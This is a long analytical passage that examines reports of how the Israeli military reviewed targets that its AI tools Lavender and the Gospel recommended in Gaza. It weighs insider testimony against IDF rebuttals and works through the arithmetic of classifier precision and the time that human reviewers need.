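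One confirmation is still more than Abraham's officers described. The two accounts may refer to different weeks. The IDF could have gone from two confirmations to one in the first days and then, for junior suspects, to almost none after the sample check. Another person familiar with the work described a similar progression to The Washington Post. At the beginning of the war, this person said, "they cut the work in half", which seemed acceptable in wartime, but later "they sometimes cut all the work". The person also said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Readers can't tell whether this is independent support for the male check or comes from one of Abraham's six officers talking to a second newspaper.

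Less evidence supports the claim that some soldiers did no checking at all. One intelligence officer, whom the newspaper also calls a soldier, said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

The newspaper also reports that in the early days about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. It doesn't say who supplied this range or how many cases fell near either end. Even the shortest time is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. An analyst who spends five hours on a recommendation is doing more than stamping it, so the rubber-stamp description can't fit every case.

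The soldier said that the IDF obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate, but they could confirm only a man's identity, and some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether he still belonged to Hamas.

The same soldier's unit had to estimate civilian numbers for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, using a version of the phone-signal method. If the software estimated a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less, it displayed a green light, and the case could go to a commander. The soldier was stunned by how crude this was, since it ignored children without phones and phones that were switched off. Without the software, he said, staff might have telephoned people to see whether they were at home, which would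 have been slower but more accurate.

There is also some evidence that Unit 8200 later saw a gap in its ability to check these tools. Before the war it had cut Arabic specialists, and by 7 October engineers and other technical staff made up 60 per cent of its employees. *Man replaced by machine*, Ynet's summary of The Washington Post's investigation, cites three sources who said the unit has since increased its recruitment of Arabic-speaking analysts, some of them to evaluate and criticise AI systems. This is a sensible remedy for software that mistranslates slang, but it came too late to help in autumn 2023.

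### What the film "NAZA" adds

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice film festival on 10 September 2026. In an article published that day, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers who worked from behind screens. The film has drawn criticism in Israel. The directors had already used some of the testimony in their investigations for +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, so the film is not an independent check on that reporting.

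Its most important testimony about review comes from an officer who knew a great deal about the people in the houses he cleared for bombing. He describes hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was going about its normal life, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the house. When the interviewers asked him why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

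Unlike B., who approved targets he knew almost nothing about, this officer knew that a family was at home and approved the strike anyway. More time or better surveillance would not have changed his decision if he believed that his superiors wanted the house destroyed.

Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that killing civilians was the purpose of the system, and that the presence of the intended target was almost incidental, since in many cases he turned out not to be there. One officer's understanding of his orders can't establish that for the whole army. Some of the earlier testimony also fits this conclusion badly, because the army's limit on civilian deaths stopped some strikes, at least while it was low. B. recalled that when the army lowered the limit for a time, his team found it very difficult to attack, because they couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home.

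### How many people support each claim

The source counts in the table can't be added together, since the journalists may have spoken to some of the same people. Both American newspapers also obtained documents, but they cite interviews for their claims about how reviewers identified militants.

| Claim about review | Support | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had no time to examine a target in depth | One source from the targeting directorate | +972 Magazine and Local Call, November 2023 |
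| A reviewer spent 20 seconds on each target | One officer, about his own work | Abraham |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of six officers | Abraham |
| Officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence | Several of the six officers | Abraham |
| At times the only required check was that the target was male | Several of the six officers, and one person who may be among them | Abraham; The Washington Post |
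| The IDF cut the required human-derived confirmations from two to one | Two people | The Washington Post |
| Some soldiers attacked without corroborating Lavender at all | One soldier | The Washington Post |
| Verification varied from unit to unit | At least eight officers | Kingsley |
| In some units a Lavender listing was enough | Three officers | Kingsley |
| Hours often passed between the civilian-risk assessment and the strike | Eight officers | Kingsley |
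| An officer knew that families were at home and still cleared strikes | One officer | Abraham and Szor |
| Air force analysts asked for more drone checks for civilians, with little result for weeks | Internal military assessments | Kingsley |

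## How does the Israeli military answer, and can the accounts be reconciled?

The IDF disputes most of this testimony, and its main statement is still its June 2024 paper. It updated the paper on 19 October 2026 without marking the changes, but the central claims are older. The passages on Lavender appear in The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, published before the update. The IDF (2025) also described the analysts' role in nearly the same words in its reply to The New York Times.

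### The IDF's case for its tools

The IDF argues that its tools help analysts search the large amount of intelligence it holds. Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides many of its weapons among civilians, so the evidence about one house may be spread over a dozen datasets. An analyst who can't search them all will work from whatever turns up first. The IDF says the tools reduce the risk of error by directing the analyst to relevant, up-to-date information, and that they produce no intelligence an analyst couldn't otherwise reach. This argument is reasonable, since in the invented case of the house in Gaza City, a good search might find the report that the calls came from next door.

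The rules also forbid analysts to base a target solely on a suggestion from the Gospel or an entry in Lavender, "regardless of how accurate they are". This rules out the reasoning that Abraham's sources described, in which a sample check showing 90 per cent accuracy justified adopting Lavender's lists. Every intelligence officer must follow these rules, including the duty to examine each suggestion independently.

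The IDF also says that Lavender is a database, not a list of people to attack, and that staff regularly update and verify its data. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, found this distinction unclear. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect list potential targets. But the distinction makes sense if an entry only starts an investigation, just as police can keep a database of suspects without arresting everyone in it. A unit that treated an entry as the result of the investigation would be using the database as a list of people to attack.

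The IDF adds that critics ignore the circumstances of the war. Thousands of militants had invaded Israel, rockets were falling on its cities, and a second front might have opened in the north. The IDF also points out that the law sets no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes. A high number of strikes therefore doesn't prove that the checks failed, although each strike still has to be lawful.

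Finally, the IDF says that people can stop a bad strike after the analyst has finished. Its response to the film, summarised in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, says that the later stages have led staff to demand more intelligence, choose different weapons and cancel strikes. The closest thing to a figure is in Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, a report from the May 2025 offensive, in which defence sources said that officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality concerns or the possible presence of hostages. If the sources are right, some officers did refuse strikes. But both reasons concern who else was present, so the figure does not measure how often anyone noticed that the target was the wrong man.

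### Have the tools reduced civilian harm?

The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. It told the Associated Press, in a story that Fortune (2025) carried, that the tools had often reduced civilian casualties. It explained this by saying that analysts who can compile information effectively are more accurate, but it gave no casualty figures and did not compare strikes planned with and without the tools.

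The claim is plausible for some kinds of software. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. Software that models a building's surroundings can help planners choose a direction of attack that may send the blast over open ground instead of into the house behind. This would save lives whether or not the man in the building was a militant, so it is not evidence that the tools identify targets correctly.

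The tools could also reduce the harm from each strike while increasing the total harm. Suppose they cut the average number of civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but also let the air force find and attack 300 houses instead of 100. Deaths would rise from 200 to 300. The IDF's claim that the tools made strikes safer would then be compatible with its critics' claim that more civilians died because of them.

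Some outsiders doubt even the claim about accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser who estimated the Gospel's output in 2021, thinks Western armies must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China. But when he considered in The Washington Post whether it was a game-changer in quality as well as pace, he said, "I don't think so." His doubt deserves attention because he supports the technology, but it is an opinion, and he gave no error rates either.

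### The dispute over "NAZA"

The Times of Israel saw the film at a screening for journalists in Tel Aviv and criticised how the directors handled their sources. The film gives no age, pseudonym or military role for most of the 24 interviewees and alters their voices, so viewers sometimes can't tell them apart. The number of interviewees also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they describe different things, such as an AI system or soldiers burning homes. Only one interviewee supports the claim that the army approved a strike on a single operative, expecting it to kill 500 civilians.

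Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’: IDF publishes full response to ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF denies ever planning, approving or carrying out a strike with an expected toll close to that.

The Times of Israel also found errors in the subtitles. A soldier says in Hebrew that "Ahmad and his entire family" are in a home, but in the subtitles he says they "will die". This is a serious mistake in a film about intent, because it turns a statement about where people were into a prediction of their deaths. It matters less for the question of review, since the soldier's actual words still show that he believed the family was in the home.

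The directors did not ask the IDF for comment before the release. The IDF says it had to write its response from a representative's notes from a public screening and from published accounts. The directors should have asked, since the IDF might have corrected details or supplied dates, but their failure to do so does not make the testimony false.

The Guardian, which produced the film, defended it in a statement quoted by Arab News. It said the team had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders directly involved in authorising strikes, used leaked classified documents, and verified particular strikes. If so, the reporting behind the film is much stronger than what appears on screen. But viewers have to take this on trust, because they can't tell which claims the documents support and which rest on one person's memory.

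The IDF mainly objects that the witnesses usually describe only the early intelligence stages and speculate about the rest. The Guardian answered that the participants included people from operations and final authorisation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece, reports this answer but argues that what matters is whether the people who made claims about final decisions had seen those decisions being made, not how many participants came from each branch.

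That is a good test, and it weakens some of the film's larger claims, because an analyst who marks a house may not know what a lawyer said about it an hour later. But it supports the insiders' accounts of review. Checking whether a man is a militant is one of the early intelligence stages, so intelligence officers are the right witnesses to how it was done. The IDF's objection also does little to show that someone else would have caught the officers' mistakes, since the lawyer and the commander mostly relied on the analyst's file.

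### Where both accounts can be true

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, proposed a way to reconcile the two accounts soon after the Lavender investigation. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, he argues that the IDF correctly describes what it designed the tools to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the insiders describe what staff did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. He also points out that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second check.

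Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected that Elliott was accusing an army of widespread crimes on the word of unnamed people whose credibility he could not assess. Cox thought it just as reasonable to conclude that the IDF cared about the law and had used technology to improve its targeting. Elliott replied that many of the sources' claims agreed with the IDF's own. They do, but mostly on undisputed points, such as that the tools sort intelligence and that a person approves the target. That agreement doesn't corroborate B.'s claim that he spent 20 seconds on each target.

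Elliott's approach still works well for several of the claims. The IDF says that analysts must examine each target independently, and B. says that he didn't. Both statements can be true if B. broke the rule or if his superiors told him to ignore it. Either explanation would be uncomfortable for the IDF, because the rule would have protected nobody during the weeks when analysts ignored it.

Three officers told The New York Times that some units treated a Lavender listing as enough evidence, and they may be right about those units even if the rule forbade it. The IDF replied that it was "currently unaware" of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It noted that these were three people out of more than 100 interviewees, and that it could not examine the knowledge or credibility of anonymous sources. The complaint about anonymity is fair, but the IDF could investigate without the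 officers' names by searching its own files for targets with no supporting evidence except a Lavender entry.

The Washington Post's report that the IDF cut the required confirmations from two to one is consistent with the official account, because one piece of human-derived intelligence in the file means Lavender is not the sole basis for the target. Even B.'s check might satisfy a very literal reading of the rule, since a voice on the telephone is a second piece of information. But hearing a man's voice gives almost no evidence that he is a militant, because about half of Gaza's population is male. The ban on a "sole basis" therefore protects people much less than the requirement of an independent examination, and an army could obey the ban while neglecting the examination.

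The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about what happened after a strike. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped checking whether it had killed junior suspects. The IDF says that it assesses the aftermath of strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. In its reply to The New York Times, it mentioned tens of thousands of targeting missions. Even 900 incidents out of 20,000 missions would be less than 5 per cent, and the reviewed incidents are probably those that led to a complaint or killed a large number of people. The army could therefore have carried out all these reviews without learning whether most of its junior targets were the right men.

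The IDF comes close to agreeing with its critics about the checks for civilians. It accepted that in certain phases officers lacked the time or resources for the most thorough checks, but said that this broke no law. However, it said it occasionally used neighbourhood evacuation rates to estimate casualties, while The New York Times's sources said it did so routinely.

The accounts disagree in a similar way about civilian limits. The IDF says it never gave blanket authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It says a threshold only determines how senior the approving commander must be, and that commander must still judge the strike individually. An officer with authority to approve anything up to 20 might well have seen the threshold as an allowance. The written rule doesn't establish whether he also judged each strike individually in practice.

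### Where one side must be wrong

Abraham's sources said the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. The IDF says its directives never allowed officers to rely on a listing alone. If someone with the authority gave that approval, the IDF's account is wrong for that period. Otherwise, several officers misunderstood or misreported their orders.

The June 2024 paper can't settle this because it is poor evidence of what analysts were instructed to do in October 2023, eight months earlier. It describes the regulations "in force", and in it the IDF says that it updates its procedure as needed. The IDF has also said that it adjusted some operational regulations immediately after 7 October, though it linked these changes to the fighting inside Israel and did not mention the rules for confirming a target.

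Accounts of what Lavender does also conflict. In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a ...". But three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Davies and McKernan, in *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*, compare the denial with a video of a talk in which Colonel Yoav spoke of "finding new terrorists" with machine learning.

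The IDF could say that Yoav's tool was no longer in use, which is possible. It could also say that the tool only ranked people and left the identification to an analyst, but this defence is weaker, because ranking people by their resemblance to known militants is a way of predicting who else is one. In its later paper, the IDF does not repeat this broad denial. It instead denies that the tools select targets autonomously, which hardly any of the insiders claimed. A database can also hold a score for each person in it, so Lavender may be both a database and a prediction system.

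The IDF has also become more careful in how it describes the Gospel. In November 2023 its website described a system that used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as translated in The Washington Times (2024). By June 2024 the IDF was saying that the tools could not generate targets on their own. This is not a complete reversal, because the IDF had also said in the earlier text that the Gospel made a recommendation to a person. But the IDF has some responsibility for the impression that machines produce targets, because it advertised how fast its system produced them.

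The accounts conflict most over purpose. Abraham and Szor say that the army killed civilians intentionally, and the IDF says this distorts a system it built to limit harm. Both sides accept that the army estimated civilian deaths before strikes. As The Jerusalem Post observes, the important disagreements are about how reliable those estimates were, what limits the army set and what officers did when an estimate approached those limits. The estimates alone don't establish what the army intended, because a commander can use one to decide to cancel a strike or to know how many deaths he is accepting.

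### Records that would settle the dispute

The IDF probably has most of the evidence that could settle these questions, if its staff kept it. It could release much of that evidence as counts and dates without exposing informants or interception methods.

- **Review logs** would show which files an analyst opened before approving a target. If the logs for October 2023 show analysts opening the intercepts and informants' reports behind most Lavender entries, B.'s experience was unusual. If they show only the entry and a voice recording, it was not.
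- **Time stamps** would show how long a recommendation stayed with a reviewer, and how long before a strike someone last confirmed where the target was. They need careful reading, because an analyst may approve a file in 20 seconds after working on the same man all week.
- **Rejection rates** would show how often reviewers disagreed with the software, provided the IDF separated mistaken identity from civilian harm and gave the total number of recommendations. The hundreds of targets that officers disqualified in 2025 could be half of those proposed or one in a hundred. The reasons for rejection would also help engineers correct the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.
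- **The orders in force in October 2023** would show whether anyone gave the general approval that Abraham's sources described, and whether the IDF formally reduced the number of confirmations. The report on the sample check would be just as useful, since officers say that the approval depended on it.
- **Strike investigations** would show whether the people the army killed were the people it meant to kill, and whether those people were militants. The IDF said in January 2025 that it was examining many hundreds of incidents and allegations. To measure how often reviewers were wrong, investigators would also need a random sample of the strikes that nobody complained about, including strikes on junior suspects whose deaths the army never confirmed.

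## How does a system mark a person, and what does a 10 per cent error rate mean?

Outsiders don't have the IDF's report on the sample check, only the result that intelligence officers gave to Abraham, which was that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent error rate could mean that one marked person in ten is a civilian, or that the program marks one civilian in ten. In a population as large as Gaza's, the second would mean that far more civilians are marked.

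### From known members to a score

Computer scientists call a program that sorts people into groups a classifier. Outsiders know about Lavender's scoring mainly from the officers in Abraham's article, which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, reprints almost in full. The article also draws on Colonel Yoav's talk at Tel Aviv University and on *The Human-Machine Team*, Yossi Sariel's 2021 book, which describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The IDF still rejects this account, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

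The developers of such a classifier start with people whom intelligence agencies already consider members of an armed group. They give the program data about these people, such as their phone contacts, photos and social media connections, and the same kinds of data about everyone else. Each measurable characteristic is called a "feature". Sariel's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. He writes that people choose the features at first and that the program later finds features itself.

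The program looks for features that are more common among the known members than in the rest of the population. Suppose that 3 per cent of people are members, and that members are 20 times as likely as others to share a chat group with a known militant. Someone in such a group would have about a 38 per cent chance of being a member. If he also changes phones often, and members are five times as likely to do that, his chance rises to about 76 per cent. But this calculation treats the two features as independent evidence, and a man who repairs phones for a living might have both because of his job.

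Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A score of 80 may mean only that a person resembles known militants more than someone with a score of 70 does, not that 80 out of 100 people with that score are militants. The developers can find out the actual proportion only by investigating people with that score.

Finally, people choose a cut-off, and the program marks everyone who scores above it. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav said in his talk. A lower cut-off finds more members but also marks more civilians, so whoever sets it decides how many civilians to put at risk to find each additional militant.

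### Learning without confirmed civilians

Human Rights Watch studied Yoav's presentation and believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. It identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning", which developers use when they have confirmed examples of what they are looking for but none of anything else. In this case the confirmed examples are known members. Everyone else is unlabelled, including Gaza's civilians and members whom Israeli intelligence has not identified.

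This makes mistakes hard to count. If the program gives a high score to an unlabelled taxi driver, he may be an unknown militant or a civilian who sometimes drives militants around. The developers can't tell which from the training data, so a person has to investigate him.

Statistical methods can estimate the error rate, but they usually assume that the known members are a fair sample of all members. That is doubtful here because, by B.'s account, Israel knew few of the junior members. The known members were probably more senior, or easier to intercept, than the people Lavender had to find. A program trained mostly on commanders might mark a charity director who phones many people and miss a young fighter who rarely makes calls.

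Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and that the method is inadequate for informing decisions about lawful targets. The second claim seems too broad, because a score can be a reasonable way to choose whom an analyst investigates first, even if it is much too weak to justify bombing anyone. Human Rights Watch also had no access to Lavender and could not document when or where the military used it. Its objection is strongest against the practice described by the officers Abraham interviewed, in which nobody had to investigate a junior suspect once the program had marked him.

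Human Rights Watch says the Gospel probably uses the same method, though less is known about it. JINSA found that the IDF had not kept records of rejected targets, which fits this guess because the developers would have had few confirmed mistakes to train the program on.

### Who counts as a known member?

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and he was particularly bothered by the inclusion of civil defence workers.

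Civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of rubble, so during a bombing campaign they might phone one another at night, share group chats and drive towards explosions. If developers label them as militants, the program can learn to give high scores to ambulance drivers and volunteer rescuers who behave the same way. The program would be working correctly, because these people do resemble the examples. The source thought that this training made Lavender more likely to select people with "a civilian communication profile". It is unclear how many such workers were in the data, and a handful among thousands would matter much less than if they made up a third of the total.

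Human Rights Watch has a similar concern about official definitions. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. If Lavender's developers used equally broad definitions, its results would be biased in the same way. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and has not established that it happened.

The definition of a Hamas operative also changed during the war. B. said that when the army broadened it, the program started marking civil defence staff and police officers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it in the past, is an operative. Improving the algorithm would not resolve this. One source said Lavender marked some minors because the army had not required operatives to be over 17, although they normally were.

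Abraham's sources said that Lavender also sometimes misidentified people, marking those who had the same name and nickname as a militant or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in war, when people often have to change numbers or devices.

Even when a system identifies a man correctly, his phone can also mislead an attacker about where he is. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) retells a soldier's account from "NAZA" of a father who went out and left his phone in his flat. The Israeli military bombed the flat, and the soldier said the man's two young daughters died.

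### A program can be 90 per cent accurate and mostly wrong about the people it marks

Three measures describe how well a classifier works. In these formulas, "civilians" means everyone who is not a member.

- Precision = members marked ÷ everyone marked
- Detection rate = members marked ÷ all members
- False positive rate = civilians marked ÷ all civilians

A hypothetical program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members. It detects 80 per cent of the members and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the civilians. A million is a realistic number for a program that works from phone data, since Human Rights Watch cites a count of 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war. The other numbers are assumptions.

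| | Members | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 24,000 | 97,000 | 121,000 |
| Not marked | 6,000 | 873,000 | 879,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 24,000 ÷ 121,000, or about 20 per cent. About four out of five marked people are civilians, even though the program marked only 10 per cent of civilians. There are about 32 civilians for every member, so 10 per cent of civilians is a much larger group than the marked members.

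The word "accuracy" can obscure this because in machine learning it usually means the share of all people whom the program sorted correctly. This program sorted 897,000 of the million correctly, so its developers could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate, although a program that marked nobody would be 97 per cent accurate by the same measure.

To reach 90 per cent precision while still detecting 24,000 members, the program could mark only about 2,667 of the 970,000 civilians. That is a false positive rate of about 0.27 per cent, or one civilian in 364.

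The general formula is:

precision = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of the population who are members, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Because precision depends on *p*, a program that is precise in one population may be less precise in another. If only 10,000 of the million people were members, the same program, with its false positive rate of 0.27 per cent, would have a precision of about 75 per cent.

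### What did the sample check measure?

The 10 per cent that Abraham reported is almost certainly the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which means a precision of 90 per cent. The sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked, so staff could not have used it to calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate.

The length of the list supports the same conclusion. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 per cent of even 500,000 civilian men, it would have produced 50,000 false positives, more than the 37,000 people it reportedly marked at its peak. Lavender's reported precision was therefore much better than the precision of the program in the table. If the 90 per cent held for the whole list, Lavender would still have wrongly marked about 3,700 people at the peak.

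The sample size is a fairly minor problem and matters much less than what staff counted as correct. If they checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the true precision would probably lie between 87 and 93 per cent.

Abraham describes the standard for a correct mark in two ways. In one passage, he writes that the system was 90 per cent accurate in the sample at identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another, he writes that 10 per cent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. A police officer who works for the Hamas government might count as correct by the first standard but as an error by the second. If 270 of 300 marked people were affiliated with Hamas, but 60 of those were police officers or rescue workers, only 210 would belong to the military wing. Precision would then be 70 per cent by the second standard, which matters more for deciding whom the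 army may attack.

It is also unclear how the checkers knew who was a member. The sources said that staff checked "manually", which could mean a day's investigation of each person or a quick database search. If the checkers used the same call records as Lavender, a phone number attached to the wrong man could have misled them too. And because Israeli intelligence knew so little about junior members, the checkers may have found no evidence either way for many people in the sample. If, for example, they confirmed 180 of 300 people as members, cleared 20 and could not decide about the other 100, they would get 90 per cent by leaving out the undecided cases, but only 60 per cent of the sample would be confirmed members.

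The check may also have missed cases where a phone had changed hands, which B. considered the most common mistake. If the checkers asked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have counted the identification as correct even when his brother was carrying his phone.

Even if the 90 per cent figure was right when staff measured it, it may have become wrong once B.'s team began attacking people with lower scores. Suppose the program marks 10,000 people at the original cut-off, and 9,000 of them are members. The team then lowers the cut-off and gets another 10,000 names, of whom 6,000 are members. The precision of the whole list falls from 90 to 75 per cent, and the error rate among the new names is 40 per cent. An officer who still relied on the original check would think each new man had only a 10 per cent chance of being a civilian.

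The war also changed the data. On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. If Lavender treated frequent changes of address as suspicious, as in Sariel's example, many displaced families would soon have looked more like militants in the data. The sample check took place about two weeks into the war, too early to measure the effect of later moves.

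The developers may also have changed the program. If Unit 8200 updated Lavender anywhere near as often as Israel Defense reported that it updated its 2021 system, officers were soon using a different version from the one staff had checked.

One source who used Lavender said that even when an officer didn't know whether the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine". That reasoning would have required a new accuracy check whenever the cut-off, the data or the program changed significantly, and it is unclear whether anyone did one.

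### Why the film's 15 per cent is a different figure

An interviewee in "NAZA" gave a higher error rate, according to The Times of Israel. This person said that Lavender identified Hamas members from their phone behaviour with a 15 per cent margin of error and marked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to them. The interviewee added that Lavender "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of people who were not in Hamas. The newspaper thinks that one person in the film helped to develop the system. The figures deserve more weight if they came from that person, but this is hard to establish because of how the film presents its witnesses.

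The 15 per cent is probably also a share of the phone numbers Lavender marked, because 15 per cent of about a million phone subscriptions would be 150,000, more than twice as many as it reportedly marked. If so, 9,000 to 10,500 of the marked numbers were wrong, which fits the interviewee's "thousands".

Abraham's earlier figure was about people, but the film's may be about phone numbers. One person can have several numbers, so a single mistake about a man with three phones could count three times. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Lavender was less accurate than Abraham first reported, or that it got worse.

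A count of phones may also include mistakes that a count of people leaves out. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 men with one phone each, that 900 of them are members, and that 50 of those 900 have given their phones to civilians. Staff who check the names on this list will find a 10 per cent error rate, while those who check who is using the phones will find 15 per cent (assuming the other 100 phones are also in civilian hands). The two reported figures may also come from different dates, cut-offs or definitions of a member, and the larger number of phones might reflect a lower cut-off.

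The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported a third figure, that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80 per cent confidence that a target was legitimate. This sounds like a minimum score, which would not mean a 20 per cent error rate. If the scores are reliable probabilities, most marked people will score above the minimum, and the program could still have marked 90 per cent of them correctly. If the scores only rank people, the 80 per cent minimum does not show how many were marked wrongly.

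An independent audit could settle some of this, but Human Rights Watch cites none in its analysis of Lavender, and the audit that The Washington Post described concerned language software. The Lieber Institute describes whistleblowers' claims about false positives from another Israeli tool, facial recognition, which they said flagged civilians in Gaza as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. An interrogator may discover that he has the wrong man, but after an air strike someone has to check for mistakes, and Abraham's sources said that the army often stopped doing this for junior suspects.

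Auditors of Lavender would need a random sample of the names marked at each cut-off score that officers used. They would have to investigate these people without seeing their scores, rely on evidence the program had not used, and record separately whether each man belonged to the military wing and whether he was the one carrying the phone. They would also need to report how many cases they could not decide, so that cases without evidence were not counted as correct.

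## Can people check recommendations that arrive at this rate?

A program that marks the wrong person one time in ten would do much less harm if reviewers caught most of its mistakes before a strike. Reviewers need enough time to do that, and even with enough time, people often fail to notice mistakes.

### The argument that people are the bottleneck

Yossi Sariel argued for faster targeting in *The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S, 2021), which he published under a pen name the year he took command of Unit 8200. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024) reports that The Guardian later identified him because of what it called a "significant security breach". In the book, he imagined a war in 2035 against Hezbollah, which by then has more than 200,000 rockets. He believed that an enemy whose position worsens every day will want to stop fighting, and that the army therefore has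 to keep finding and hitting new targets throughout the war.

Sariel asks readers to imagine 80,000 targets before the fighting starts and 1,500 new ones each day of fighting. He wants these to be "targets in context", meaning the army also knows whether fighters are at a rocket launcher and when it can strike without harming civilians.

In his view, people can't work at this rate. Finding 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators several years, and within weeks or months nobody would know which of the targets still mattered. Adding staff during the war wouldn't solve the problem, because "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". He sees human bottlenecks in both finding and approving targets, and thinks a team of machines and investigators can remove them.

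The argument is much stronger for finding targets than for approving them. A machine can search millions of images for a launcher far faster than a person can, but approval means judging whether the search gave the right answer. If an army speeds up approval by shortening it, it approves more targets but knows less about each one. The scenario also involves rocket launchers, which are military objects no matter who is standing next to them. Lavender marks people, so a reviewer has to work out whether a man is a fighter, a policeman or a fighter's brother.

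Sariel wanted people to contribute to the decisions, which he called "mutual decisions" and compared to *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying in pairs. He retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Yohanan loses his study partner Reish Lakish, who used to give him 24 reasons why each new idea was wrong. His next partner gives him 24 reasons why he is right, and the rabbi says he wants to die because he no longer learns anything. A reviewer who approves every machine recommendation is like the second partner. Raising objections as Reish Lakish did takes time, however, and Sariel also wanted 1,500 new targets a day.

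### How many hours would checking take?

The amount of work is easy to calculate:

reviewer hours needed = recommendations × time per check

The table applies this to the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked at its peak. It assumes 100 reviewers each working ten hours a day, which seems realistic for a target operation that had about 300 soldiers, according to The Washington Post.

| Time per check | Reviewer hours | Time for 100 reviewers |
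|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 | about 2 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 18.5 days |
| 4 hours | 148,000 | 148 days |

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each entry. At that rate, the team would finish the list in a morning. Half an hour per entry might be enough to open the intercepts behind it and find out who has been using the phone. In four hours, a reviewer could look for a second source, ask a colleague about a doubtful translation and find the analyst who first linked the phone number to a name.

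With only 100 reviewers, four-hour checks would take almost five months, and the first files would be badly out of date by the end. This is the best case for Sariel's view. But 500 reviewers would finish in about a month, and the army needs to check only the people it is about to attack.

The number of strikes was large, but not too large for people to review. Brumfiel reported on 14 December 2023 that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza since 7 October, or about 320 a day. Reviewing each target for four hours would take about 1,300 hours a day, or 130 people working ten hours each. If reviewers rejected half the recommendations, the army would need 260 people to reach the same number of strikes. These are averages, so the busiest days would have needed more people. Troops under fire also chose some of the targets, which left no time for a four-hour review.

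Reviewing even Sariel's 1,500 new targets a day would take only 75 people working ten-hour days if each target took half an hour, or 600 if each took four hours. In the same book, he predicted that AI would almost eliminate the jobs of analysts who listen to recordings and study aerial images. He said this work then required thousands of people. Some of them could have become reviewers.

Tal Mimran's estimate that the Gospel produced about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days in 2021 supports the same point. If the army had divided these targets among 20 officers, they could have spent four hours on each one and finished in four days, well before the Gospel produced the next 200. The program may have produced targets faster after October 2023, but the army could also have assigned more officers.

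A large volume of recommendations therefore defeats review only if the staff is too small or the deadline too short, and people choose both.

### Choosing the staff and the deadline

An army can't add reviewers quickly, because they need good Arabic, security clearance and some knowledge of Hamas. Unit 8200 had itself chosen to cut its Arabic specialists before the war, and by October 2023 its commanders had to work largely with the people they had.

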